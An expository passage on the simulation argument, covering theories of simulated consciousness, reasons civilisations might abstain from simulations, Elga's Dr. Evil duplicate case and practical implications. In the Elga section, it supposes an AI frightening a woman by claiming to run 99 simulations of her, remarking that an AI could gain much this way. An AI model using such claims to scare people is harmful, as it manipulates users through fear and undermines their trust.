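The hypotheses also differ in how much they undermine science. Chalmers pointed out that believing one is a Boltzmann brain undermines the physics behind that belief. By contrast, a civilisation simulating its own past would probably give its sims physics similar to its own, so the sims' beliefs about computers could be roughly right about the world outside, although the sims would have no way to check.

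### Would a sim feel anything?

The indifference principle applies only among beings with experiences, so the argument fails if sims have none. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He doesn't assume that a program would be conscious just because it could pass for a person in conversation.

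*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) argues that a simulated brain could be conscious, against the common objection that we shouldn't expect it to feel anything because a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Unlike wetness, which depends on water, consciousness may not depend on any particular material. If it depends instead on how the parts of a system affect one another, then a computer whose parts affect one another in the same way as a brain's has what consciousness requires, whatever an observer calls it.

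Their condition requires that if someone interfered with one of the program's internal states, the others would change as the corresponding parts of a brain would. A programmer couldn't meet it just by labeling some numbers as neurons. A gigantic table that stored a suitable reply to every possible question would also fail to meet it, even though it would behave exactly like a person, because it lacks the brain's inner workings.

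Kanai and Ma don't claim that any present computer passes, and they recognise that rival theories have further requirements. In integrated information theory, for example, consciousness depends on the physical pattern of causes in the hardware. Some of its supporters conclude that an ordinary computer could simulate a system perfectly without having any of that system's experience.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject the whole approach. They hold that experience is a basic feature of nature, but that an individual subject of experience needs a living body that keeps itself going by taking in energy and repairing itself. On this view, an AI can't feel emotion, however well it imitates it, because it isn't alive. They compare particular feelings to waves, and the process of being alive to the pool of water in which the waves form.

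Their paper is about AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a pure sim, whose heartbeat and digestion are only simulated. If the theory is right, anyone who knows she is conscious could conclude that she isn't a pure sim. But she should be no more confident of this than she is of the theory. If she is 60% confident that Bekkers and Ciaunica are right, she could still be up to 40% confident that she is a pure sim.

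That theory is hard to be confident in. Bekkers and Ciaunica are right that nobody can explain how matter gives rise to experience, but making experience basic doesn't explain why only living bodies should have a point of view. Kanai and Ma's conclusions all depend on a condition that they don't establish. Neither paper gives much reason to change one's mind about whether sims could be conscious.

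If consciousness requires living tissue, simulators could still connect living brains to a simulated world. Barry Dainton argued in 2002 that we might well be living simulated lives even if computers can't be conscious. If Kanai and Ma are right, though, conscious sims may take a lot of resources. A simulator might then prefer Chalmers's zombies, which wouldn't count towards the fraction in Bostrom's formula because they feel nothing.

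### Why would anyone run them?

A posthuman civilisation might be able to run ancestor simulations but not want to. Bostrom mentions several possible reasons. Its members might think it wrong to create people who suffer, or know so much that they had nothing left to learn from their ancestors. They might also find it more efficient to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly than to entertain themselves with history.

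Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, suggests that civilisations able to simulate people would abstain out of fear. Such a civilisation can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation itself. The people it simulates may go on to run simulations of their own, and so may the people inside those. All these simulations ultimately run on machines in the unsimulated world, which have limited capacity. At some point one more simulation could exhaust those machines, or alarm whoever is running them, and all the nested simulations might be switched off.

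Harris argues that cheaper computing wouldn't remove the danger, because a simulated civilisation can only measure the computers inside its own world. He also answers the objection that people often ignore threats to their survival, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. He says those threats are hard to deal with because many countries must act together, whereas a civilisation can avoid this risk simply by not running simulations.

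Bostrom responds that nearly every civilisation would have to be this cautious, and the formula confirms this. Suppose 1% of civilisations mature, one in 10,000 of those ignores the danger, and each that ignores it runs a billion simulations. Then p × i × N is 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000, or 1,000, and 99.9% of people are sims. Simulators could also prevent their sims from running simulations, or end a simulated world before it used too much computing power. Either precaution would make running a simulation considerably safer than Harris supposes.

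His argument also partly defeats itself. If fear made nearly everyone abstain from running simulations, there would be hardly any sims. A civilisation that understood this would have little reason to think it was simulated, and so little to fear from running simulations. Harris notes that Preston Greene had already found a similar instability in the decision whether to create sims.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

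Ancestor simulations contain people with lives unlike ours, which is why details such as chipped mugs and green skin complicate the argument. Exact duplicates avoid that complication. In a 2004 paper, *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga considered how someone should respond to learning that he has an exact duplicate. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is.

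In a thought experiment by Elga, Dr. Evil is in a fortress on the Moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message he has every reason to trust. It says that people on Earth have made an exact duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a copy of the fortress. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be only 50% confident that he is Dr. Evil, and therefore has a strong reason to surrender.

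Elga supports the 50% figure with a case about a man called Al. While Al is asleep, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Suppose first that they wake only Al if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, so he should be 10% confident that it landed heads and he is Al.

Now suppose that they wake both men whichever way the coin lands. One of them then learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He is left with the same two possibilities as the man who woke alone, so he should again be 10% confident of the first. Let p be how confident he was of being Al before he learned this:

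0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)) = 0.1

The only solution is p = 1/2, so he should have been equally confident of being Al and of being the duplicate.

If Elga is right, a machine that could make exact duplicates of a person could change what she ought to believe about her surroundings without changing how anything looks to her. Suppose an AI that has always been truthful tells a woman in her kitchen that it is running 99 exact simulations of her, each in a simulated kitchen and receiving the same message. By Elga's principle, she should be only 1% confident that her kitchen is real. Her kettle looks and sounds the same as before, and her memory is intact. Apart from the message, only the number of other people in the same state of mind has changed.

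The AI might not have to make the duplicates, because her confidence that she is a sim should depend on whether she has reason to believe the AI's claim. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is telling the truth, she should be about 9.9% confident that she is a sim. An AI could gain a lot by frightening people in this way, so she would need much better evidence than its word. Nobody knows how to duplicate a person, so for now she should assume that the message is false.

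Brian Weatherson objected in 2005 that not knowing which of two people you are is different from knowing that the chances are equal. A person can be so uncertain that no exact probability is right. If Dr. Evil is this uncertain about whether he is the duplicate, it is less clear that he should surrender. But the objection sounds odd when duplicates far outnumber the original. If there were a million, it would be hard to take seriously someone who said he had no idea whether he was the original.

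Another objection is that Dr. Evil already knew he was on the Moon, and it is strange for him to lose this knowledge because of something that happened on Earth. An externalist about evidence might add that he can see the Moon and his duplicate can't. But the duplicate will reason the same way and be wrong.

Elga's principle also fails if there are infinitely many duplicates. Nobody can divide 100% into infinitely many equal shares, because shares of zero add up to zero and shares of any larger size add up to infinity. Even if Dr. Evil is 50% confident that he is the duplicate, surrendering might be unwise. If people know that he gives in to such threats, they have a reason to keep making duplicates of him.

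### What progress in AI changes

Evidence for or against one of Bostrom's alternatives also changes how likely the others are. Bostrom says that if our civilisation came close to technological maturity with no danger in sight, extinction would become less likely, and both abstention and simulation would become more likely. Suppose someone starts by giving each alternative a one-third probability, and thinks we would be ten times less likely to get that close safely if extinction were true than if either of the others were. If we did get that close safely, they should then give extinction about 5% and each of the others about 48%.

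Rapid progress in AI does little to favour simulation over extinction until a civilisation has survived it. A superintelligence might work out how to simulate a brain, which would bring ancestor simulations closer. But Bostrom thinks the most likely cause of extinction is a powerful and dangerous new technology, and AI could be that technology. If people built safe superintelligence and then banned conscious simulations everywhere, and the ban held, that would be evidence that advanced civilisations choose not to run ancestor simulations.

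*Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* holds that if we started running ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we were simulated. We would then have strong evidence against the two alternatives, that almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can run such simulations or that almost all that can run them choose not to. Thomas disputes this, drawing on a point Lewis made in 2013. Most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations, so finding some in our world could be evidence that ours is the unsimulated one.

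Thomas imagines an unsimulated world that runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. Before people know whether their world contains any, the odds that it is simulated are 10,100 to 1. Once they discover that it does, the odds fall to 100 to 1. They should still think they are simulated, but with less confidence than before.

The discovery would support Bostrom's conclusion by showing that at least one civilisation had avoided extinction and chosen to run simulations. But it would also count against our being simulated, because it would show that we weren't in one of the many worlds with no simulations of their own. Nobody can say which effect would be larger without knowing how simulators behave.

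### Living with the possibility

Bostrom thinks that people who might be living in a simulation should mostly carry on as they are. He recommends "brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to other people and animals". Even if simulators made our world, ordinary science is still the best guide to it, including to what will happen tomorrow.

Nick Bostrom has speculated that simulators might reward or punish the people they simulate. The simulators might be simulated too, and have the same reason to worry about whoever made them. Since nobody at any level could be sure of not being simulated, everyone would have a selfish reason to behave well.

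In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that people who might be living in a simulation should care less about others, live more for today, try to be entertaining and keep famous people interested in them. Bostrom thinks such considerations may be sound but are weak and often outweighed. They depend on guesses about what simulators like. A simulator studying kindness, for example, would be disappointed by people who cared less about others.

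Jenkins argued in 2006 that simulators would probably end our simulation at about the time we learned to build our own, which he expected around 2050, and that planning beyond that date was pointless. Even if we are in a simulation, this assumes a lot about its operators, who might instead slow our computers down or be happy to let us build simulations. Anyone who stopped saving for old age because of this argument would be taking a large risk for a very uncertain reason.

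Bostrom thinks the simulation hypothesis could matter when people create a superintelligence. In a 2024 paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he suggests that simulators or other very powerful beings may have established norms, and that we may have moral and selfish reasons to build an AI that would respect those norms. But he can't say what the norms are, so it is hard to see what developers should do differently.

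Eric Schwitzgebel gives the hypothesis less credence. In *1% Skepticism* (2017), he defends giving a total of about 1% to all radically sceptical scenarios, including dreams and simulations, and argues that even this much doubt can affect decisions. For example, an afternoon of gardening might bring you 100 units of pleasure next summer, while an afternoon of reading would bring you 99.5 today. If there is a 1% chance that your world will end before next summer, the gardening is worth only 99, so reading is the better choice. Few decisions are that close, and a 1% doubt wouldn't give most people enough reason to cancel a pension or neglect a friend.
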